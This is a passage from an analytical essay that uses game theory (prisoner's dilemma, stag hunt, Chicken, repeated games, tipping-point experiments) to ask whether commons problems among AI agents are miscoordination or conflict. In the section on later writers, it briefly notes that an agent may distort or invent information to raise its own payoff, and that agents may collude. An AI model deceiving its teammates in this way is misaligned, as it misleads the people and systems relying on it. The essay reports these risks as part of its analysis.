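Raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 10 increases the measure from 0.75 to about 0.95. The sucker's payoff isn't in the formula, so the measure reflects greed but not the loss a cooperator suffers when the other player defects. This is why the stag hunt, where the only reason to defect is fear, scores zero.

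Axelrod also claimed that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes conflictful behaviour more likely. Hausken objects that incompatible preferences alone don't make people aggressive, because aggression also depends on what a player can win by challenging the other and on the chance of winning. He also rejects using best payoffs that the players can't obtain together, arguing that strategic reasoning makes them irrelevant.

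Hausken has in mind games in which each player holds out for a different equilibrium, but his second objection would matter a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma. If we ignore the payoff of 5 because no sensible opponent will allow it, each player can hope for at most 3. Both can get 3 at once, so the measure drops from 0.75 to zero. People who prefer the coordination label argue similarly that nobody can expect to keep the payoff of 5. Both arguments fail because a player only needs to get the 5 once.

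### One word for overfishing and war

An obvious objection to this use of "conflict" is that it covers both fishers who catch too much and armies that shell each other. The armies are trying to hurt each other, whereas the fishers may never have met and would be just as happy if their neighbours caught plenty of fish from some other lake.

The reply is that in both war and overfishing, the parties have missed a bargain that would have left all of them better off. Suppose two states claim territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each can expect 30 from war, so any peaceful division that gives each more than 30 is better for both. The fishers could likewise all gain by catching less. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers widely regard uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make credible commitments as major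 causes of costly conflict. Either could also prevent a fishing agreement.

This is a good reason to study the two together, but the analogy has limits. A threat works because one party is prepared to make another worse off, whereas the damage from overfishing is a by-product. The definition also fits coercion less well than it fits war. If an extortionist's victim pays at once, nothing need be wasted, so the result can lie on the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict. The practical measures differ too. Hammond and colleagues' examples of governance include US legislation on human oversight of nuclear decisions and international efforts to restrict autonomous weapons, neither of which would help much in managing a fishery.

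*New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's short announcement of the full report it published, describes conflict slightly differently, as failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". The full report doesn't require the differing goals to be the cause. If two companies' agents want to trade but lose the deal because a message arrives garbled, the companies have different goals and the outcome is wasteful, so it is conflict by the full report's definition. It isn't conflict by the announcement's wording, because a working connection would have been enough for the deal to go through.

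### What later writers do with the scheme

Several works published in 2026 adopt the three categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and some of them draw the line between miscoordination and conflict differently. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) imagine AI agents that negotiate licences on behalf of writers and artists. They use the categories, citing Hammond and colleagues, to describe three ways such a market could fail. They class unmanaged commons as conflict. But they describe miscoordination as individually rational agents reaching a poor joint result when a better one was available, and they offer the prisoner's dilemma as a classic model of it. That description would also cover the commons.

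Jurcys and Fenwick treat two of their examples as miscoordination, but an author and a buyer want different prices, so Hammond and colleagues' definitions would make both conflicts. In one, a dozen buyers' agents ask for the same work at once, the author's agent raises the price, and all the buyers walk away. In the other, the author's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while the buyer's agent leaves after two. The classification affects the remedy in the second example. If the author's agent disclosed its rule, every buyer would refuse three times to get the discount. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its rule secret, which it wouldn't have if the two sides only lacked a common protocol.

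Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, draw a sharper practical conclusion than Hammond and colleagues do. They call miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives, and recommend communication standards, shared conventions and better handling of errors. They argue that conflict and collusion follow directly from agents maximising their own utility, so safety training won't reliably prevent them. For these problems, they propose institutions that can impose sanctions.

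Their terminology is less consistent than their argument. A few paragraphs before adopting Hammond and colleagues' scheme, they list "miscoordination" as a risk in which locally rational policies produce globally harmful outcomes, a definition from their own earlier taxonomy. The prisoner's dilemma fits this definition exactly. Later they describe games in which each player gains by abandoning the best joint outcome, and call this "the coordination problem". A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), repeats the three categories unchanged alongside other taxonomies, including one of measures against collusion.

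Li and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, but their own list of multi-agent risks has no category for conflict. They list collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures. An overused commons might count as emergent harmful behaviour, which they define as system-level behaviour that no individual agent was designed to produce. That definition doesn't address whether any of the agents gained from the behaviour.

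*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts risks by what the agents do, with headings such as tacit collusion, priority monopolisation and competitive task avoidance. One of its risks is hard to classify by the agents' goals, because an agent with private information may omit, distort or invent details to improve its own payoff even when the team has a shared objective. Engineers who looked only at the stated objective would diagnose miscoordination and add a communication channel, which the agent could then use to mislead its teammates.

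## The case for a third category between the two

Each agent in an overused commons gains by taking more, but all of them would prefer that everyone took less. Neither "coordination failure" nor "conflict of interest" covers both facts, so some writers put social dilemmas in a class of their own, between games where the agents only need a common plan and games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

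The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about games between these extremes, now usually called mixed-motive games, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Bargaining is one example. Following Schelling and the mathematician John Nash, Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) describes a bargaining problem as one in which all the parties prefer any of several self-enforcing agreements to having none, but rank those agreements differently.

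Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a boat and the owner would accept as little as 60. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, but any increase in the price is a gain for the seller and an equal loss for the buyer. If they agree on 80 and swap the boat for cash on the spot, neither has a reason to undo the deal. The prisoner's dilemma mixes shared and conflicting interests differently. Players with the same payoffs have little to argue about, since mutual cooperation is the obvious bargain, but each gains by breaking it.

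Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, credits Schelling's 1978 book with describing both the traffic light as a self-enforcing convention and the commons as a prisoner's dilemma. Stein built a theory of international agreements on this contrast.

### Coordination and collaboration among states

Stein, a political scientist, gave two reasons why self-interested states with no government above them set up "regimes", by which he meant arrangements where states decide jointly instead of each deciding for itself.

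Stein called the first a dilemma of common aversions. The states don't all favour the same outcome, but they all want to avoid the same one, and each state's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, two neighbours that broadcast on the same radio frequency drown each other out. The remedy, which he called coordination, works through conventions and needs no enforcement.

The second is a dilemma of common interests, in which independent choices lead to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is the classic case, and Stein also included international commons. He called the remedy collaboration, which requires ways to detect cheating and make states comply. His terms can mislead, because he classified the prisoner's dilemma under "common interests", while Hammond and colleagues classify it under conflict.

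Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with slight changes, gives trade as an example. A country can gain by putting up barriers while other countries' markets stay open. When many countries did this in the 1930s, trade collapsed and incomes fell. For collective goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute, Stein cites a 1971 article by Russell Hardin (not Garrett Hardin, who wrote about the herdsmen) that analysed collective action as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

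Stein also described situations that produce no regime. If independent choices give one state its favourite outcome and leave the other aggrieved, the satisfied state has no reason to negotiate. He argued that states don't need a regime in the stag hunt either, because they agree on the best outcome and will reach it as long as each knows what the other wants. At most they need reassurance, which is how he explained some extradition treaties. His dilemmas therefore fall between situations with nothing to resolve and situations that one party has no reason to resolve.

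Stein's test for self-enforcement is strict. An arrangement passes only if a defector suffers at once, and from its own defection rather than from others' responses to it. The convention of driving on one side of the road passes, because a driver who switches sides is immediately in danger. A fishing agreement fails if a nation that overfishes suffers only when its neighbours retaliate next season. Stein contrasts his test with that of the economist Lester Telser, who counted an agreement as self-enforcing if the prospect of future losses was enough to keep people to it. Two fleets that restrain themselves for fear of retaliation have a self-enforcing agreement by Telser's test, but by Stein's they are still in a social dilemma and have found a way of policing it.

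Stein doubted that repeated play could sustain cooperation among states. Such cooperation requires the parties to expect the game to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear, and the stakes are often so high that each defects for fear of exploitation unless they have an agreement. The argument is plausible for nuclear rivals, but less so for villages along an irrigation canal, which can't easily move away and seldom fear for their survival.

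In one of Stein's intermediate cases, one party would defect whatever happened, and the other would cooperate if it could count on its partner. A suitable regime would restrain the first party and only reassure the second. In another, Chicken, the two drivers can adopt a convention about who yields, or both can agree to swerve. Agreeing to swerve gives both drivers their second-best result, but it needs enforcement because each would gain by driving on if the other swerved.

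He also pointed out that a dilemma for the parties may suit everybody else. The rest of society is glad when both prisoners confess. Rival companies could escape their dilemma by fixing prices, which Hammond and colleagues would call collusion, but customers are better off when they fail to do so. Showing that some agents are in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to show that anyone should help them out of it.

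Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with a coordination model, varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power. He concluded that the basic solutions to the two games have different consequences for a regime's institutionalisation, stability and adaptability, and for the role of a dominant state. On institutionalisation, Stein argued that collaboration is more likely than coordination to produce formal institutions because it has to be enforced.

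### Matching capabilities to games

Stein and Snidal sorted problems into types, whereas Dafoe and colleagues place games along a line from pure common interest to pure conflicting interest, with mixed motives filling the broad middle. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each if we consider only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three or more players, since two of them can usually gain by cooperating against the others.

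They found that AI research had concentrated on pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, even though pure conflict is rare. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that about 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

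Dafoe and colleagues place the games on a line, then ask what the players in each would need to cooperate. In the easiest case, two researchers choose between two problems. One strongly prefers the first, and the other is happy to work on either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know about the colleague's preference, they may end up on different problems, but understanding the other's payoffs is enough to prevent this.

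In a stag hunt, two hunters may both understand the game and still fail to cooperate, because each may fear that the other will go after hares. Communication can help. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is to hunt the stag, so the first hunter does best by keeping their word.

Talk is less useful in Chicken. One driver can announce that they will drive straight, but the other may pretend not to hear or not to believe it. A credible commitment to drive straight, such as visibly removing the steering wheel, makes swerving the other driver's best choice. This prevents a crash but gives the driver who commits the better payoff, and if both commit at the same moment, they collide.

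A single conditional promise to cooperate is enough in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the four-assistant commons. Suppose one assistant binds itself to hold back only if the other three do. If one of those three takes a unit anyway, the bound assistant takes one too, and the defector ends with zero, the same as if it had held back.

Suppose two assistants bind themselves to hold back only when both of the others do. If one of the others then takes while the other holds back, the one that takes gets minus 2 instead of zero. Each unbound assistant now does best to hold back if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to take, it should still take as well, because it gets minus 4 that way and minus 6 by holding back. The two unbound assistants are therefore in a stag hunt, which they can solve if they can communicate, so binding half the group is enough.

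Where none of this suffices, Dafoe and colleagues turn to institutions. They use the word for conventions and informal norms as well as formal rules, so it doesn't distinguish arrangements that need enforcement from those that don't. But they separate institutions that help players settle on one of several equilibria from those that intervene more strongly, by changing the payoffs or linking the game to other games. They also report Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important problem.

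An experiment in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the difference matters for learning programs too. As programs learned to play several social dilemmas, a "planning agent" gave them extra rewards and punishments, which it chose by predicting how each program would adjust. The programs learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise very probably have learned to defect. After 4,000 rounds of training, the planning agent was switched off and the programs played another 4,000. In some games they kept cooperating, while in others cooperation needed continued intervention, though the extra rewards required became smaller over time. We would expect roughly this from Stein's distinction, since cooperation can outlast temporary incentives only if it is an equilibrium.

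The stag hunt and Chicken both lie somewhere between pure common interest and pure conflict, but they have different remedies. The remedy must therefore depend on more than the amount of conflict in a game.

### Splitting the prisoner's dilemma in two

The mixture can be measured exactly. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-player game is the sum of two simpler ones, and that there is only one way to split it. In the first, the players always receive the same payoff, so they are a team. In the second, whatever one player wins the other loses. If an outcome gives A a payoff of *a* and B a payoff of *b*, the formula is

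(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2)

The shared part of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is this game:

| Shared part | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

The competitive part is this one:

| Competitive part | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 2.5 |
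| **A defects** | 2.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

Adding the two tables cell by cell gives the original game. In the shared part, cooperating is better for A by 0.5 if B cooperates and by 1.5 if B defects. In the competitive part, defecting is better for A by 2.5 whatever B does. In the original game, A therefore gains 2 by defecting if B cooperates (the game's greed) and 1 if B defects (its fear).

The same split works for other games. The road game has no competitive part. For the rest, the table below uses the payoffs from the earlier examples to compare how much each part favours one choice over the other. Hunting hares and driving on count as defecting.

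| Game | Gain from defecting in the competitive part | Gain from cooperating in the shared part, if the other cooperates | Gain from cooperating in the shared part, if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3.1, 3, 1, 0.9) | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt and Chicken combine the same incentives in different arrangements. In both, the competitive part favours defecting by 1.5. In the stag hunt, the shared part outweighs this when the other player cooperates, so cooperation can sustain itself. In Chicken, it does so only when the other player defects, so one player ends up yielding. The prisoner's dilemma differs from both because the competitive part outweighs the shared part whatever the other player does.

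This gives the third category a sharper definition than "mixed motives". Almost every game is mixed, but in a social dilemma of this kind the competitive motive outweighs a real common interest whatever the other player does. The margin can be narrow. In the last row of the table, the temptation of 0.1 is the competitive gain of 1.1 minus the shared gain of 1, so a small change in either could reverse which motive is stronger.

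Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what the players should receive if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. Their example is two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if vendor 1 went to the beach and vendor 2 to the airport. But vendor 2 would then earn only $80, so it won't go to the airport without compensation.

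Kalai and Kalai's solution adds the best result in the shared part, $340 each, to the value of the competitive part, which is $100 for vendor 1 and minus $100 for vendor 2. Vendor 1 receives $440 and vendor 2 receives $240, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 to work at the airport. Each ends up $140 better off than when both work at the beach. Without the payment, none of the four outcomes is better for both vendors than working at the beach together.

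The method has limits, some of which Kalai and Kalai acknowledge. It assumes that payoffs are money and that the players can bind themselves, so it shows what a bargain would be worth but not why anyone would keep it. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) developed it into a fuller theory, but still for two players who can transfer payoffs.

The split also depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying B's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10 gives neither player a reason to act differently. But B now gets 50 by defecting against a cooperator, so this outcome has the largest total, and B's defection becomes part of the common interest. That is reasonable if the payoffs are dollars, since B could compensate A out of the 50, but it means little if they stand for satisfaction, or for minutes of waiting that matter more to one user than to another.

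### Dividing the catch, then policing it

Fearon raises a different objection, which applies to anyone who sorts whole situations into types, including Stein and Snidal. He argues that nearly every attempt at international cooperation involves both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma, so political scientists who debated which was more common were arguing over a false choice. States must first bargain over which of many possible versions of a treaty to adopt. They must then enforce it, because most treaties leave the parties with some reason to cheat. The bargaining resembles a coordination game in which the players prefer different equilibria, and the enforcement resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

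His examples are mostly about arms control and trade, but the two phases fit a shared fishery well. Suppose two countries fish the same stock, and the catch it can sustain is worth 1 a year. One draft treaty gives the first country 0.6 of the catch and the second 0.4, and another reverses the shares. Until they sign one, both overfish and each loses 0.1 a year. After signing, a country that cheats earns 1.5 a year until the other notices, and then both overfish permanently.

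In Fearon's model, each country holds out for the better treaty until one gives in. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)))

Here *x* and *y* are the first country's shares under the two treaties, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are each country's yearly losses without a treaty, and *r* is the rate at which both countries discount the future. A country with a rate of 10% values a gain next year about 10% less than the same gain now. With the numbers above, the formula reduces to 0.2/*r*.

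A second condition determines whether the countries will keep the treaty. The country with the smaller share *z* will comply only if the time its cheating would go unnoticed is no longer than

ln((*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)) / *r*

where *a* is the yearly gain from cheating and *c* is that country's yearly loss without a treaty. The table gives both results at three discount rates.

| Discount rate | Average wait for a treaty | Longest undetected cheating the treaty can survive |
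|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 7.5 years |

Patience makes the treaty easier to enforce, because a country that cares about the future has more to lose if its cheating is discovered. But it also makes the treaty harder to reach, because a better share is worth more to a country that expects to enjoy it for decades. Many theorists had argued simply that a longer "shadow of the future", or greater concern for later payoffs, makes cooperation more likely. Fearon credits Snidal with suggesting earlier that it might also make states care more about how they divide the gains, although Snidal thought the stability of a coordinated arrangement would usually matter more.

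The terms of the bargain also affect enforcement. At a discount rate of 10%, an even split would survive 4.7 years of undetected cheating, while a 90/10 split would survive only 1.3 years, because the country with a tenth of the catch has so little to lose. A fisheries commission that focuses only on patrols may therefore end up enforcing a division that one country never had much reason to accept.

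The long waits in this example depend on the countries having only two drafts to choose from. If the drafts were 51/49 and 49/51, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would fall from two years to about two months. Fearon acknowledges that states can usually divide things more finely than his model allows, and suggests they may fail to do so because each new offer requires agreement among ministries and interest groups at home.

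He also warns against judging the two phases by the negotiations we see. If states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Serious negotiations will mostly concern problems where enforcement looks feasible, and in those cases bargaining may seem to be the main obstacle. A survey of fishing treaties could therefore underestimate the importance of cheating, because the fisheries where cheating is hardest to stop might have no treaty.

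The standard prisoner's dilemma leaves out the first phase because it has only one outcome in which both players cooperate. The four-assistant commons leaves it out too, since the users are identical and the best outcome is for nobody to take an extra unit. If one user ran a hospital and another a hobby website, they could all agree to limit their requests and still argue over the size of each quota. An access key could enforce the quotas, but the users would still have to agree on them first.

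### How far a middle category helps

The third category is a better description than either of the other two because it includes both the shared preference and the temptation. But "mixed-motive" is too broad to indicate a remedy. It covers the boat sale, the stag hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, which respectively call for an agreed price, a promise, a rule about who yields and an enforced contract. Stein's narrower class is more useful because it specifies that the parties need monitoring and a way to secure compliance.

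Not everyone can use a third category. A taxonomy of AI failures with one heading for agents that share a goal and another for agents whose goals differ must still put the overused commons under one of them. It belongs under conflict because the users' goals differ, and Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict already covers mixed motives. An engineer choosing between publishing a request rate and requiring an access key also has only two options. On Stein's analysis, the key is the better choice, because what he calls "collaboration" can't rely on a convention alone.

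Fearon's phases complicate this choice because the answer can differ for two parts of the same problem. The fishing countries might divide the catch by a convention, such as shares in proportion to past landings, and still need inspectors. Hammond and colleagues class both tasks as conflict but list different remedies for them, equilibrium selection for the first and incentives or governance for the second.

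The category also depends on which rules are already in force. A reliable fine of 2 units ends the dilemma of Ostrom's two herders. A visitor who arrived years later would see both herders willingly keeping to their share and might conclude that the meadow had never needed enforcement.

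## The case that most real commons are coordination problems

Some writers accept that agents in a prisoner's dilemma will defect, but doubt that most fisheries, pastures and shared services are prisoner's dilemmas. Herders who share a pasture meet every season, so each can respond to what the others did last year. Many resources also tolerate moderate use and collapse only beyond some limit. In either case restraint can be an equilibrium. The users then need to trust one another or agree on a plan, but nobody has to force them to hold back.

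### Doubts about the standard model

The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987) argued in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* that in many problems of supplying shared goods, such as peace and clean rivers, people's preferences are those of Chicken or an assurance game. He agreed that the players of a single prisoner's dilemma won't cooperate, but he argued that people usually face the choice again and again. He was opposing the view, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, that the state is justified because people can't supply themselves with these goods unless a government makes them contribute.

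Taylor also pointed out that someone has to provide enforcement. Taxpayers must fund the police, and a villager who punishes a neighbour for overgrazing goes to trouble that benefits the whole village. Each would rather leave this to others, so a community that tries to end one dilemma with sanctions faces another over who provides them. He therefore treated cooperation without sanctions as the basic solution.

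Runge's 1984 article *Institutions and the Free Rider* starts from the similar observation that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma helps explain why institutions break down but not why people create them. If each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, as in an assurance game, people have a reason to set up institutions to coordinate their choices.

Cole and Grossman (2010), in *Institutions matter! Why the Herder Problem is not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, apply the idea to Hardin's pasture. Like Ostrom, they object that herders have options the prisoners lack, such as communicating and cooperating. They conclude that a proper model would resemble an assurance game, in which defecting is not always best, but that the herders may still fail.

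The argument assumes too quickly that because herders can talk, their payoffs change. An agreement doesn't solve the problem if each herder gains by breaking it. The herders' freedom matters only if they use it to change the payoff from defecting, for example by hiring a guard. Until they do, the pasture can still be a prisoner's dilemma.

There is some historical support for the optimists. Taylor writes that villagers generally kept the commons of the European open-field system in good health for many hundreds of years. But he questions whether these commons were open to all, and if villages limited who could graze, those limits may explain their success. Whaling is evidence against the optimists. In the 1950s and 1960s, hunters brought the blue and fin-back whales close to extinction, although they knew they were killing more than the stocks could replace. Seventeen countries had set up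 a commission to regulate the hunt, but it had no power to enforce its rules.

### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two assistants repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, without knowing which round will be the last. The discount factor, *d*, is the weight each puts on the next round's payoff compared with this one's. It can reflect impatience or the chance of another round, so *d* = 0.75 can mean that the game has a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

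One possible strategy, which game theorists call Grim, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect in every later round. Against a Grim player, a cooperator earns 3 a round. A defector earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that. We can compare the two by averaging over rounds, with later rounds counting for less. Cooperating gives an average of 3 and defecting gives

5 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 5 − 4*d*

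When *d* is 0.5 or more and both players use Grim, neither gains by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

A Grim player who meets someone who always defects gets 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, an average of *d*. With *d* at 0.75, the choice between the two strategies looks like this:

| | B plays Grim | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Grim** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **A always defects** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

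This is a stag hunt. Fear is 0.25, and greed is minus 1 because always defecting against a Grim player earns 2 instead of 3. A player still gains 2 in any single round by defecting on a cooperator, but the later cooperation they lose is worth more.

Whether a player should risk cooperating depends on how likely the other is to cooperate. Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Against such an opponent, Grim averages (3 + *d*)/2 and always defecting averages (6 − 4*d*)/2, so Grim does at least as well when *d* is 0.6 or more. The table shows how sure a player must be that the other will play Grim for Grim to be worth playing.

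| Discount factor | Always defecting against Grim | Grim against always defecting | Confidence needed to play Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | about 6% |

The conditions are much easier to meet in the version of Hardin's pasture in *Reflections on the commons*, where a lone overgrazer gains only 1 and mutual overgrazing leaves each herder 10 worse off. Restraint is an equilibrium there once *d* reaches about 0.09, and it is risk-dominant at about 0.17. Herders who think another season together is even moderately likely are therefore in a stag hunt.

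### The folk theorem and the choice of an equilibrium

Always defecting is still an equilibrium however patient the players are, since nobody gains by cooperating alone. But there are many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting.

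For example, A might defect every fourth round while B always cooperates, and both switch to permanent defection if either breaks the pattern. Over a long run A averages 3.5 a round and B averages 2.25. Unlike A, B would prefer equal treatment, but with *d* at 0.75 the pattern is still an equilibrium because B would earn even less by breaking it.

Repetition therefore removes the need for a court to hold the players to a cooperative pattern, but they must now all expect the same pattern, and they may disagree about which one. This disagreement is the bargaining phase that Fearon describes.

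Taylor assumes that rational players will reach an equilibrium if everybody prefers it to all the others, so he doesn't count an assurance game as a collective action problem. Some evolutionary models also give reason for optimism. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cite work by Binmore and Samuelson, among others, showing that under certain conditions only cooperative strategies are evolutionarily stable. The paper itself surveys how people play infinitely repeated games for money.

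### What people do in repeated dilemmas

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors. In the repeated games, each person kept the same partner throughout a game, saw the partner's choices, and knew the chance that the game would continue after each round. Everyone played at least seven games, so they had time to learn. Papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had co-written supplied 67% of the choices, but the main results also hold in the rest of the data.

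Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that repetition had only a modest effect on cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute this to participants' inexperience. For the payoffs of a 1978 experiment, their statistical model predicts that raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first game, about 39 points in their seventh, and 61 points in their fifteenth.

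Putting the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 into the same fitted equations gives these first-round cooperation rates:

| Game | Single round (*d* = 0) | Repeated (*d* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 56% |
| Seventh | 20% | 56% |
| Fifteenth | 10% | 64% |

These rates are regression predictions, not rates observed with these payoffs. They suggest that experience mainly teaches people to defect where cooperation can't last. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette), one of the experiments in the survey, also found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium.

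But people often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, against 14% elsewhere. Where it was risk-dominant, meaning the better choice even for a player who doubted the partner, 56% cooperated, against 16% elsewhere. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as often as in a single-round game.

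Fear matters in a repeated game in a way that it doesn't in a single round. One experiment with *d* at 0.75 had the same greed, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, as the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but 16 times the fear, which is like changing the sucker's payoff in that game from 0 to minus 15. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but a player had to be 80% sure that the partner would cooperate, instead of 20%, for cooperating to be worth the risk. Cooperation in the experiment was very low.

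People's expectations also depended on whom they had met. A person whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually a different person. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore end up with very different habits, as we would expect in a stag hunt.

Dal Bó and Fréchette remark that repeated games with a high enough discount factor are in a way coordination games. Their data support this view but contradict Taylor's assumption that players will find the equilibrium they all prefer. A community in a stag hunt can stay at the bad equilibrium for a long time, so users may manage a commons badly even if it is a stag hunt.

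The pooled games also leave out the state of the resource, which matters in a real commons. In an experiment by Vespa that the survey describes, people drew on a common pool that regrew at a fixed rate. Most commonly, people based their choices only on how much was left in the pool, so they didn't punish anyone for having taken too much. This behaviour became less common as the rewards of full cooperation rose, so people may use punishing strategies only when enough is at stake.

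### A commons with a limit

A sharp limit on use can make restraint an equilibrium even in a single round. Suppose each of the four assistants gains 4 by taking an extra unit of the database's capacity. Up to two can do so without harming anyone, but if three or four do, the database fails and all four lose 10.

| Others who take | Payoff if it takes | Payoff if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
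| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −10 |

Taking is no longer always better. An assistant that expects exactly two others to take should hold back, because its own unit would cause the failure. Exactly two taking is an equilibrium, because none of the four can gain by changing its choice alone. All four taking is also an equilibrium, because each gets minus 6, while an assistant that held back alone would get minus 10. Two of them would have to hold back together to save the database.

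All four assistants prefer any outcome with two takers to the one in which all take, so being stuck with all four taking is a coordination failure even in the economists' strict sense. But there are six ways to choose the two takers, and each assistant would rather be one of them. If three insist on taking, they cause the failure that all want to avoid. The four could draw lots or, if the game repeats, take turns, which would give each an average of 2. Nobody would have to enforce the draw, because an assistant that lost and took anyway would end at minus 6.

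This depends on everyone knowing where the limit is, because uncertainty about it can turn the coordination game back into a social dilemma. Suppose the database might fail at the third taker, at the fourth or not at all, each with a probability of one third. A third taker gains 4 but adds a one-third chance of losing 10, an expected loss of about 3.3. The same is true for a fourth taker. Taking is now better whatever the others do, so all four take and each can expect to lose about 2.7, though they would all be better off if nobody took.

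### Experiments on tipping points

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this effect in experiments modelled on climate negotiations, where countries fear passing a tipping point, a level of greenhouse gases beyond which the damage would be abrupt and severe. Barrett, an economist, had argued that a treaty to avoid a known catastrophe needs little enforcement, because a country that breaks it would bring the catastrophe on itself. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), he and Dannenberg found that fear of a known threshold made collective action virtually certain. Uncertainty about how much damage would follow made little difference.

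Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how precisely people knew the threshold. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip the group bought paid each member €0.05. These payoffs alone form a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip cost its buyer a net 5 cents but earned the group 50 cents.

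The threshold added a second incentive, because every member lost €15 if the group's chips fell short of it. In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips, which the group could reach if each member bought all ten of their cheap chips and five expensive ones. In the other versions a computerised wheel drew the threshold at random from a range centred on 150, after the students had bought their chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

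The width of the range should determine what selfish players do. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back. If the range is *W* chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to the buyer. A selfish player therefore gains by buying it only if *W* is less than about 15.8. Each chip within the range was worth buying for the group as a whole in every version.

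| Threshold | Width of range | Results in ten groups | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four groups were certain to avoid it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | No group avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

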